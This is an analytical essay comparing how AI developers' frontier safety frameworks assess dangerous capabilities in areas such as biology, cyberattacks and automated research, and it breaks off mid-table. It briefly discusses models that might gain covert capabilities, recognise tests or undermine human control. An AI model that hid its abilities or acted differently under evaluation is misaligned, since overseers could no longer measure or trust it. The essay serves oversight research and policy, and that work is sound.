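# Safety commitments that name what to assess but leave the method open

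## What do AI companies promise when they promise to test for dangerous capabilities?

A frontier safety framework sets out how an AI developer will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. The risks covered most often are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are all documents of this kind, and each centers on an if-then commitment.

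In advance, the developer sets a capability threshold, which is a description of an ability that would make a model dangerous. The developer promises that if a model reaches the threshold, it will have certain safeguards in place before it releases the model, and in some cases before it continues training.

The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) works through one example. The "if" is a model whose advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. A footnote suggests that this could mean a chance above 10 percent for someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. The "then" is that the company may offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent even a determined user from getting such advice, and must keep the model's weights (the numbers that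 make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A company that cannot do both should not release the model or even store it. Part of the appeal is that people who disagree about when or whether such models will arrive can still agree on the rule, because it requires safeguards once such a model exists and little more than some testing until then.

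Developers could have tied their safeguards to computing power or risk instead of capability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, compares the options in its brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). The computing power used to train a model is easy to measure but only loosely related to harm. A limit on risk itself would be the most direct. Aviation regulators set such limits, as acceptable probabilities of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but they have a long record of flights and failures to work from, and AI developers have nothing like it. Capability is a compromise between the two, though the brief lists how to determine that a threshold has been crossed as an open question.

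### Where the frameworks came from

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic (2023) put the first such policy into effect on September 19 of that year. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

In May 2024 sixteen companies, later joined by four more, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to publish a framework, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and "assess whether these thresholds have been breached". They did not specify a method for this assessment and noted that their approaches might evolve with the science. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve frameworks published by December 2025, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind,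 Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds, and in seven the company says it intends to test in a way that does not underestimate the model. California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish such frameworks.

### The vocabulary of testing

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would help cause severe harm, for example by asking it a set of questions about what went wrong in a virology experiment. The developer compares the result with a baseline, which is the performance of a human, a tool or an earlier model. For the virology questions, the baseline might be medical professionals' scores. Uplift is how much better people do a task with the model than without it. To measure it, researchers might give one group of biology novices the model,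 leave another group with ordinary web search, and compare how many in each group complete a laboratory procedure. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts, computing budget or further training. For example, a tester might retrain a model so that it stops refusing questions about pathogens.

The pass mark is the test score at which a developer treats a model as near or over a capability threshold. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic set one at 50 percent overall success on a list of tasks meant to show early signs that a model could copy itself and survive without help.

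A determination is a developer's formal decision on whether a threshold has been reached, and a system card is the report it publishes with a model, including the safety test results. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a share-sale filing of November 10, 2026, in which Anthropic told investors it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold" for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. The company based this on the models it expected to build and on its overall rate of progress. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, it said that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the card covers a single model and the filing covers the direction of the company's research.

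### From a written threshold to a determination

Suppose a threshold describes a model that can significantly help people with basic technical training to make a biological weapon. The Carnegie Endowment primer sketches an experiment that could in principle settle whether a given model meets it. Testers would recruit determined people without expertise, give some of them the model, tell them all to produce and release the weapon, and count the successes. Nobody can run this experiment, so testers use substitutes. They can give participants laboratory tasks that use a harmless stand-in for the pathogen. They can have a human expert play a future model over a chat channel, see where novices need help, and turn the transcripts into automated questions. A cheaper option, and the most common in 2024, is to quiz the model on chemistry and biology.

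Answering the quiz questions is easier than guiding someone through weapons production, so a model that does badly on the quiz probably cannot provide that guidance. But a high score does not show whether a model can.

Between the sentence in the framework and the determination, then, somebody has to make a series of choices. They come roughly in this order:

1. The threat scenario: who is trying to do what, and where would they get stuck without help? The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report on industry practice, notes that help with building a weapon and help with stealing one need different tests. If the experts pick the wrong obstacle, a model can fail the test and still be useful to an attacker at some other step.

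2. The test tasks. A developer can compare a new model with an older one on standard benchmarks, which takes days. It can test for the particular skill that experts consider the obstacle, which takes anywhere from a few days to a couple of weeks. Or it can stage a large part of the scenario, with human participants where the danger is misuse. The Frontier Model Forum regards staged trials as the most realistic method and also as too demanding to repeat for every model.

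3. The baseline. A model may look alarming beside the tools of 2021, which is the comparison OpenAI uses for biology, and unremarkable beside a competitor's current chatbot. Anthropic in 2023 ruled out comparison with other companies' language models, on the ground that one dangerous model does not make another acceptable. Where the baseline is human, the result also depends on how expert the people are, how long they get, and whether they can look things up.

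4. The version of the model. Developers save many snapshots during training, and the version they release has usually learned to refuse dangerous requests. A test of that version measures willingness as well as ability. Some developers therefore keep a version that rarely refuses, just for testing. Some also test an earlier snapshot and try to infer what the final model can do, but the methods for this are not yet reliable.

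5. Elicitation. The Frontier Model Forum advises matching the effort that a realistic adversary would make, which means guessing at the adversary's money and skill. Anthropic in 2023 gave a figure instead: whatever the best known techniques could bring out for less than 1 percent of the total training cost. Either way the answer ages, because users keep finding better techniques after release.

6. The pass mark. How good is too good? Many developers take the performance of human experts as the line, and some set the alarm lower to leave a margin. The Frontier Model Forum calls this one of the hardest parts of the work and offers no detailed guidance on when a capability becomes concerning enough to need safeguards.

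7. The weighing of mixed evidence. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, yet the same tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that stronger models are out before they finish. At this point a company can wait for proof of danger before it adds safeguards, or demand proof of safety before it leaves them off. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, record that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

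If each of the seven choices had only two defensible answers, there would be 2⁷, or 128, ways to get from one written threshold to a determination. Many of them would give the same result, and nearly all would for a model well below the threshold, but the results would differ more often as models got close to it.

### How much a promise binds

The Seoul signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. This promise is about the outcome, so a company breaks it by releasing a model that is too dangerous, whatever its tests showed. The signatories also promised to assess whether a model had breached a threshold, and a company can keep that promise with almost any serious assessment.

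A promise that also states how to assess is more demanding, and Anthropic made one in 2023. It promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training effort, adjusted so that better techniques count as extra computing power) and every three months. It aimed to design the tests so that a model would trigger them at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. A model that narrowly avoided triggering a test could then increase at most fourfold in effective compute before the next one, which would still leave it short of the danger point. Anyone with the training records could check whether the company had kept to the schedule. For biological weapons, however, the policy contained no finished tests, only a statement that the company was developing them with outside experts.

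The promise about outcomes depends on the assessment, because that is how a company learns whether the "if" has come true. A strict rule about safeguards does little if the company can use almost any test to decide when it applies. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (2025), Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, cites critics who found the thresholds too loose to work as triggers because reasonable people could read them differently. The UK government had proposed a standard that would address this complaint, under which several observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has met a threshold.

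Anthropic does not claim that its newest policy meets that standard. In version 3.4, the latest in METR's *Published company policies*, the company wrote that it could not give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations would decide the matter. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also separates the company's own plans from stricter safeguards that it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to adopt alone. Both the condition for acting and the promised response have therefore become looser.

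### Method discretion and drift

Method discretion is the developer's freedom to choose the tests, baselines, pass marks and elicitation methods, and to decide how to weigh the evidence. Drift is a change in a result or determination caused by a change in the method rather than in the model.

Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of solving each task in a test on any one attempt. With one attempt per task, its expected score is 20 percent. If the testers allow four independent attempts and count a task as solved when any of them succeeds, the expected score is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 percent. With a pass mark of 50 percent, switching from one attempt to four between reports would move the same model from below the mark to above it.

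Companies sometimes change a test because it was flawed. Anthropic allowed for this in 2023. If a model set off an alarm and the safeguards were not ready, the company would pause training and examine whether the test had been too cautious. If it had been, the company could write new tests, provided it updated the public policy before resuming training. This provision is sensible, but a company in a hurry would also want to use it. Outsiders have little chance of telling whether a company changed a test to fix it or for convenience unless the company publishes the results under both methods.

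The company making these choices usually also wants to release the model. The Carnegie Endowment primer warned that voluntary commitments should not be expected to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. This interest can bias testing even when a company acts in good faith, because people look harder for mistakes in results they dislike. A team that gets an inconveniently high score has every reason to ask whether the test was fair. A low score invites fewer questions, even though weak prompts, a broken tool or a refusal can give a dangerous model the same score as a harmless one. An assessor with no stake in the release would have the same freedom and would also make mistakes, but would have less reason to err toward low scores.

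According to the Frontier Model Forum, most developers keep their assessment teams separate from the teams that build the models, and some may write down their tests, scoring and planned analysis before they begin so that nobody can adjust the criteria afterwards. The Forum also cautions that testers often discover flaws in a design only while running it, so settling every detail beforehand may sometimes be undesirable.

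Companies can also use their discretion to be more cautious. Anthropic says that when its tests left real doubt about whether a model had passed a threshold, it applied the safeguards anyway, and that it turned on the stricter set for the relevant models in May 2025. It could do so at reasonable cost to the business, but it warned that this may not hold at higher levels of capability.

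## What does each company's framework fix, and what does it leave open?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each name the dangers they will look for and roughly when they will look. None names a test that every model must take or gives a score at which a model counts as dangerous. The frameworks differ a good deal on other choices, such as how hard testers have to try and who makes the final decision. For example, testing a model that still refuses dangerous questions would go against OpenAI's framework, but the main text of Anthropic's policy doesn't rule it out.

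### The current texts

Anthropic's policy is at version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, dated April 17. OpenAI works from two documents. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its own scheme for the most serious risks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers much of the same material to satisfy California law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. When OpenAI published the second document, it wrote that the first "remains the foundation".

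The Preparedness Framework may soon change. In August 2026 OpenAI told reporters that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In its own announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company promised only to "evolve" it. Two weeks later OpenAI still cited the 2025 framework when it announced that its model Astra had reached one of the thresholds. Anthropic plans a separate policy on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

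In the table, a scaffold is the software around a model that lets it plan, use tools and work through long tasks.

| | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers named | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; manipulation (without risk tiers) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; AI research and misalignment |
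| Tests named | None | None required; an outline of the current biology tests as an example | None | None |
| Numerical pass marks | None | Set in advance, not printed | Set in advance, not printed | None printed; "alert thresholds" may draw on scores |
| Elicitation standard | None in the main text | What the expected attacker could get out of the model, using top settings, almost no refusals and the best available scaffolds | One-time results count as a lower bound | "Appropriate" scaffolds, computing power and other aids |
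| Baseline | For novel weapons, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Tools of 2021 for weapons; the company's own research in 2024 for self-improvement | Tools of 2021 for weapons | A world without generative AI for misuse; historical rates of progress for AI research |
| Timing | A Risk Report every three to six months, and extra analysis for significantly more capable models | Before each covered deployment, sometimes during development | Before deployment; every six months, a decision on whether to update the report | Before a new model's first external release; again for later versions if they are materially more capable |
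| Who decides | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The Safety Advisory Group recommends, company leadership decides | As in the Preparedness Framework | An "appropriate governance function" |
| What the company must publish | Evaluations, results and reasoning, with redactions | For major deployments, the scope of testing, the evaluations and the reasoning, with redactions | Details of the assessments, in system cards or other reports | No duty to the public; an aim to inform governments in some cases |

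Choosing a pass mark in advance constrains a company's staff even if the mark is secret, because they would have to knowingly change it to get around an unwelcome result. A secret mark is much less useful to outsiders, who cannot tell whether this year's model faced the same mark as last year's.

The baselines are more definite, but they differ between companies. For help with weapons, OpenAI compares the model with the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic uses a world with the best AI models of 2023. Because these baselines are all in the past, the comparison does not get easier to pass as public chatbots improve. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons has no baseline. It covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, so testers have to decide what to compare that help with.

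### OpenAI: automated tests first, expert studies if needed

The Preparedness Framework contains the most detail on how to test. OpenAI sets two thresholds for most dangers. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level creates a new route to severe harm, and needs safeguards during development.

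Before releasing a covered model, OpenAI runs a set of automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations because they can keep up with frequent releases. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. Staff compile the results in a report to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. If the scores stayed below the indicative thresholds, the group may close the matter. Otherwise it can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", which is slower and more expensive work such as a laboratory study, probing by human experts, or an assessment by an outside organization. The group sends its recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which can reject them.

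OpenAI too regards some tests as good only for ruling a capability out, so a high score leads to further assessment, while a low score can end it. The group can order a deep dive if it suspects that a score is misleadingly low, but it doesn't have to, so a lot depends on how well the automated tests elicit the model's capabilities.

OpenAI's framework sets a fairly demanding standard for elicitation. Its tests should approximate the "full capability that the adversary contemplated by our threat model could extract". Testers should use the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds. The company also treats the capability found in any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what users may later get out of the model.

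OpenAI's text still doesn't set a number of attempts per task or a budget for the work. One team could give the model a single try at each problem and another could give it fifty, and both could say they had matched their imagined attacker, because OpenAI also decides what that attacker looks like. The same choice affects further training, which OpenAI mentions as a step for models whose weights it plans to release. Someone who stole the weights of an unreleased model could also retrain it, so whether testers should try this depends on whether the company's threat model includes such a thief.

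Scores on tests with indicative thresholds inform the determination but do not settle it, because it also "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Suppose a model scores 70 percent on a virology test with an indicative threshold of 60 percent, and a deep dive finds that some of the questions had leaked into the training data. The framework would allow the Safety Advisory Group to decide either that the leak explains the high score and the model is still below the High level, or that the leak explains only part of the score and the threshold has been crossed.

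*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the present version, promised "clearer operational guidance on how we evaluate". But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, argues that the framework contains next to nothing about the evaluations, so readers must turn to the system cards, where the quality of the evaluations is mixed. This criticism is fair about the tests themselves but too harsh about the elicitation rules. Only one passage in the framework describes what the tests contain, and it outlines the biology tests in use at the time. Those tests covered five stages of making a weapon, from the idea to the release, with questions on matters such as fixing failed laboratory procedures. OpenAI offers them as an example and does not promise to keep them.

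OpenAI has discretion even earlier, when it chooses which dangers to track. A danger must meet five conditions, one of which is that OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for harm. OpenAI does not track nuclear weapons, explaining that much of the relevant knowledge is classified and that nobody can fully study the problem without access to it. So the framework sets firm thresholds only where testing already looks feasible, and OpenAI does research on dangers that are hard to measure.

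### How OpenAI reached a determination on Astra

OpenAI applied these rules to a difficult case in the summer of 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* reports that, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests on Astra, OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI dates this conclusion to August 7. On September 1, after more evidence and evaluations, it said in *Path to Astra* that it now believed Astra met the threshold, making it the first model to do so.

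The Preparedness Framework does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that a model has crossed a threshold. In the Governance Framework, OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold "out of an abundance of caution" because it could not rule this out, but this does not oblige it to do so again. With Astra, OpenAI could have waited for the later tests before making any determination, as long as it began work on safeguards in the meantime. The Preparedness Framework requires that work when a model appears likely to cross a threshold.

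If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In 2025, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. In August 2026, when it had not yet made the update, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models meant for release, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and required stricter security for all work with Astra. Some training and testing of Astra already met the stricter requirements, but a significant number of other jobs stayed paused. Under the framework, OpenAI has to judge both whether a model is at the Critical level and whether its new safeguards meet a Critical standard, and the framework contains few criteria for checking either judgment.

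### What the second OpenAI document adds

The Governance Framework adds two dangers, manipulation and loss of control. It sets no tiers for manipulation, because OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Loss of control has three tiers, most of which OpenAI describes as exploratory. Weapons and cyberattacks also have three tiers each. OpenAI calls the cyber tiers "measurable thresholds", but it has published only verbal descriptions of them. At the second cyber tier, a model can automate complete operations against "reasonably hardened targets". One tester might take that to mean a server with current updates and default settings, and another might take it to mean a company network monitored by security staff. A model could easily break into the first and fail against the second.

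The two OpenAI documents also define harm very differently. In the Preparedness Framework, severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Governance Framework, following the law, includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Yet the threshold for helping novices make biological weapons has the same wording in both. If OpenAI had derived the threshold from the amount of harm, it should differ between the two documents. OpenAI probably kept its existing thresholds and placed them under the legal definition. That is understandable, but it means the harm figures, the most exact numbers in either document, have little influence on what counts as a dangerous capability.

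### Google DeepMind: alert thresholds and tracked levels

Google DeepMind's critical capability levels are its capability thresholds for severe harm. In April 2026 it added tracked capability levels for harm that is significant but not severe. A model that reaches either kind of level needs an assessment of the remaining risk and, where necessary, safeguards, though the requirements are lighter at a tracked level. The company also sets alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels, to identify models that might reach a critical level before its next full assessment.

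Google DeepMind has two tracked levels so far. One concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and has almost the same wording as the critical level above it, with "significant" harm in place of "severe". The other concerns stealth and situational awareness (a model's ability to learn about its own circumstances and use them). A model reaches this level when Google DeepMind cannot rule out that, without further safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control. Under this wording, weak or ambiguous evidence should lead to a finding that the model has reached the level. OpenAI's thresholds have no such wording.

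A staff member at GovAI, an AI governance research organization, reviewed the new version in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* and welcomed the tracked levels because they start risk management before a risk becomes severe. The reviewer also found the stealth level vague, since Google DeepMind does not specify which evaluations would determine whether a model has reached it. The reviewer added that the company does not explain how to distinguish significant harm from severe harm. Without that distinction, two assessors could agree on a model's capabilities but assign it different levels.

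The company has even more discretion over the alert thresholds. These "may draw on evaluation results, expert assessments, and other sources of information", so an alert threshold does not have to be a score. When a model reaches one, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and writes a response plan. If it concludes that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may consist of moving the alert threshold. For example, the alert for cyberattacks might be a score of 60 percent on a set of hacking problems, and a new model might score 65. If experts look at the transcripts and judge that the problems were too easy, the company can raise the alert to 80 and still comply fully with its framework.

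Such a change may be justified, and the framework also allows Google DeepMind to adjust the thresholds when fast progress has made its safety margin too thin. But the framework doesn't commit the company to publishing an alert threshold or a change to one. Anthropic's 2023 policy required a public update for this kind of correction.

The critical levels for misuse are also difficult to assess. For cyberattacks, a model reaches the level if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". If N is the number of serious attempts, p₀ and p₁ are the chances of success without and with the model, and H is the harm from one success, then the additional expected harm is roughly N × (p₁ − p₀) × H. A good test can help estimate the difference between p₁ and p₀, at least on substitute tasks, but not the number of attempts or the harm from each success.

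In an invented example, the model raises each attempt's chance of success from 1 to 3 percent, and one success would cause $50 billion in damage. The extra expected harm is $1 billion if there is one attempt (0.02 × $50 billion) and $10 billion if there are ten. The analyst's estimate of the number of attempts may therefore affect the result more than the test team's findings do. Google DeepMind's framework doesn't give a figure for severe harm or the details of the "reference scenarios" that its weapons level refers to. The company acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

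On elicitation, the company says it will "seek to apply appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations". Inference compute is the computing power a model uses while it works on an answer. Almost any serious effort could count as "appropriate". The aim is still ambitious, because testers should consider the systems people will probably build with the model later, as well as the model as it stands.

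For AI research, Google DeepMind can use information about its own progress as evidence, alongside tests. It reasons that outsiders are unlikely to try harder than the company to speed up this research, whereas they might try harder to get a weapon design out of its model.

The framework does not name the person or committee that makes the determination. The GovAI reviewer called the governance section thin and noted that it omits who can block a release and what happens when internal teams disagree.

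### Anthropic: an argument in place of a fixed test

Anthropic describes some of its thresholds concretely. To reach the one for novel weapons, a model must let a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world. The weapon must also be able to do damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Unlike the other two companies, Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks.

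Anthropic's policy leaves almost entirely open how the company should find out whether a model can do this. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic asks developers for a "strong argument" that the risk is low. For itself, it promises to publish Risk Reports with its evaluations, their results, any other evidence it considered, and its reasoning. It also promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, and mentions capability evaluations as one way to do so. A report could rest on laboratory trials, on a survey of the company's own researchers, or on quizzes and a good explanation of why they are enough. Anthropic concedes in the policy that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

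Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August bases its assessment of misaligned models on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and a later one is that the analysis of possible threats is sufficient. The report also lists limitations, including the possibility that models recognize tests more often than the company believes. Readers can examine each claim and disagree with a particular step, which is hard to do when a company states only that a model is below a threshold.

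The policy does not require Anthropic to discuss how its evaluations have changed since the previous Risk Report. Each report must review the previous one and discuss changes in safeguards, certain decisions to use models internally, and changes to the company's safety goals. Anthropic could replace every test between one report and the next, describe the new ones fully without explaining why the results look different, and still comply. Because each report already reviews the previous one, an explicit comparison of old and new methods would be a small addition.

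The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, make the determination. The officer also proposes changes to the policy and makes the judgment calls on how to interpret it. Staff comment on weaknesses in the method before the CEO and officer decide, and at least 200 employees see the unredacted final report. The company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve a report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose. In certain cases, outside reviewers also examine the report.

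### Deciding when a model needs testing

All three companies save their fullest assessment for models that are new or strong enough to need it. This is reasonable, because developers produce many versions of a model and most differ little from the one before. But someone then has to estimate a version's capabilities before deciding whether to test them.

Google DeepMind counts versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. It fully assesses a model before the first external release, except for some low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. It fully assesses a later version only if that version is materially more capable and the company believes the increase could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. To decide, staff look at the version's origin, size and scores on general benchmarks, and they may run lighter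 forms of the tests for dangerous abilities. If they skip those lighter tests, they could miss a version that has improved mainly at one dangerous skill and whose general scores have changed little.

OpenAI covers every frontier model it plans to release externally, and smaller updates if they bring "unexpectedly significant" increases in capability. The Safety Advisory Group settles unclear cases. Under the Governance Framework, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the published report on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the European code.

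Anthropic has the firmest schedule. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, regardless of what it has released, and each report must describe the situation as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Between reports, it must also publish an analysis of any newly released model that it judges significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already publicly analyzed. For certain powerful models used internally, it must do so within 30 days of determining that they pose significantly greater risks. These deadlines apply to publishing an analysis, and the policy sets no separate schedule for the tests.

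### Where the thresholds contain numbers

The clearest numbers in the capability thresholds concern AI research. OpenAI puts self-improvement at the Critical level if either of two indicators is met. The leading indicator is a superhuman research agent. The lagging indicator, which can be observed only after progress has accelerated, is AI producing a generation's worth of model improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. Anthropic's threshold is either a doubling of the rate of progress, with further conditions, or models that could replace all its research staff at up to five times the cost. Google DeepMind gives no figure and refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

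If AI tripled the speed of a company's research, the company would be past Anthropic's threshold of a doubling but short of OpenAI's threshold of a fivefold speedup. Google DeepMind would have to decide whether a threefold speedup is substantial. The comparison is rough because OpenAI counts the weeks between model generations and Anthropic looks at gains in overall capability.

These numbers measure a company's research over months, so a quick test of a model can't check them. They appear here and almost nowhere else, probably because a developer can observe its own research speeding up but has no record of novices building weapons with and without its model. The numbers still leave the method open, because someone has to choose which benchmarks show progress and decide when two improvements are equivalent.

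### What the documents cannot show

Comparisons and scores of frameworks are based only on what companies have written. METR's figure of seven out of twelve means that seven companies say in writing that they intend to bring out a model's full ability. It doesn't measure how well they do so. The table above has the same limit.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques. These included best-of-N (letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer) and chain-of-thought prompting (having the model reason in writing before it answers). The policy in force still contained the demanding elicitation rule of 2023, which a reader would have had to rate highly. Anthropic considered the risk that it had substantially underestimated the model's capabilities low. It had also finished one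 round of tests three days late, replaced some of the specified placeholder tasks without updating the policy, and run tests in one area that were not explicitly designed to provide the promised safety margin.

Outsiders learned of these lapses because the policy had been specific enough to break and the company chose to report them. The main text of version 3.4 has no elicitation rule, so it would be hard to accuse a team of a breach for leaving out best-of-N. Even without the rule, testing may well be better today than in 2024, since Anthropic said after the review that it was tracking such gaps systematically. Companies can also do more than their frameworks require, as OpenAI did when it announced its concern about Astra more than three weeks before it was ready to say that the model met the threshold.

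## How differently do companies test for the same danger?

Leading developers use some of the same tests for hacking and for help with biological weapons, but they run them under different conditions and give the results different weight. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two tiers for hacking. Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and rated it Critical for hacking, the highest level on OpenAI's scale. Astra may be better at hacking, but the two ratings can't establish that because the companies also define their top levels differently.

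In biology the conclusions are closer. Both companies treat their best models as possibly able to help people make known weapons, and neither puts its latest model at the next level up. They use different methods to decide this. Anthropic's is easier to follow because it publishes the pass marks for its automated biology tests in the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1.

### What each kind of test can establish

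Closed questions with automatic grading are the cheapest kind of test. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, they made up about 40 percent of the biology tests in an earlier set of model cards for Anthropic, 50 percent for OpenAI and 80 percent for Google DeepMind. One of the most common is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions with images. Human experts average 22 percent on it, and Mythos 5.1 scored 58 percent. Lack of knowledge is unlikely to stop a person who has a model that scores this high, but the score doesn't show whether that person could grow a virus.

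Epoch AI argues that these are the only tests whose results people can easily compare over time and between companies, but even these comparisons are rough. Anthropic recently updated the software that runs its version of the virology test to support newer models' reasoning settings. The change made two models swap places, which is a small case of drift. On the old version, Claude Opus 5 scored 59 percent and Claude Mythos 5 scored 56. On the updated one, Mythos 5 scored 59 and Opus 5 scored 55. Anthropic doesn't regard these differences as meaningful, which seems right. By the same reasoning, a gap of three or four points between two companies' models wouldn't mean much either.

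Expert grading can cover work that has no single right answer, such as a plan for a long project. For Mythos 5.1, specialists developed catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated how much it had helped on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could give). Two of the three chemistry experts gave it a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. The median is 3 and the mean is 2, so the choice of average changes the result by a full level. With only three raters, it is also hard to tell whether the 0 came from a weak model, a harder scenario, or an expert who was bad at prompting.

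A controlled uplift trial, with one group using the model and another working without it, is the only design here that measures uplift directly, but such trials are slow and usually small. Suppose five of ten people succeed with the model and two of ten succeed without it, which would be a large effect if it were real. If the model made no difference and the same seven people would have succeeded anyway, chance would still put at least five of them in the model group about 17 percent of the time. A small trial that finds no clear uplift is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

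Anthropic may skip uplift trials for models that don't push the frontier. The human exercises it reports for Mythos 5.1 had no control group working without the model. In one exercise, Anthropic asked participants afterwards whether they could have finished the task without the model, and seven of nine said it would have been impossible. Such guesses are a poor substitute for a control group, though they cost far less.

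Simulations test whether a model can link many steps, which a test on a single software bug can't show. For hacking, testers can build a network of several machines and have the model try to get from an entry point to a target. The result depends heavily on the defenses the testers build in, especially whether anyone in the simulation notices the intruder and responds. For biology, Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of a simulated laboratory by Sequitur Research, in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design checks on its own results. This can show how well a model plans and directs laboratory work, but it leaves out contaminated samples, unsteady hands and other problems that arise in a real laboratory.

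### What Anthropic ran on Mythos 5.1

The table lists the automated biology tests and the hacking tests in Anthropic's card. V8 is the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and an exploit is code that uses a software bug to break into a system. A token is a short piece of text that developers use as a unit to measure how much a model reads and writes.

| Test | Tasks | Attempts and limits | Baseline | Pass mark | Result |
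|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology | 2 long design tasks | Not stated | None | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Questions with images, number not stated | Average over several trials | Experts' average | 0.221 | 0.58 |
| DNA synthesis screening | 10 pathogens, 5 criteria each | Not stated | None | All criteria for all 10, by at least one method | 1 of 10 |
| RNA sequence design | Predict and design sequences | 8 attempts; 2 hours of tool use and 1 million tokens | 57 people | Mean above the 75th percentile; higher mark, above the best person | Above the lower mark |
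| Virus shell prediction | 1,000 unpublished sequences | 8 attempts per condition; 24 hours and 2 million tokens | A public protein model | Mean above that model, by reasoning alone | Above the mark |
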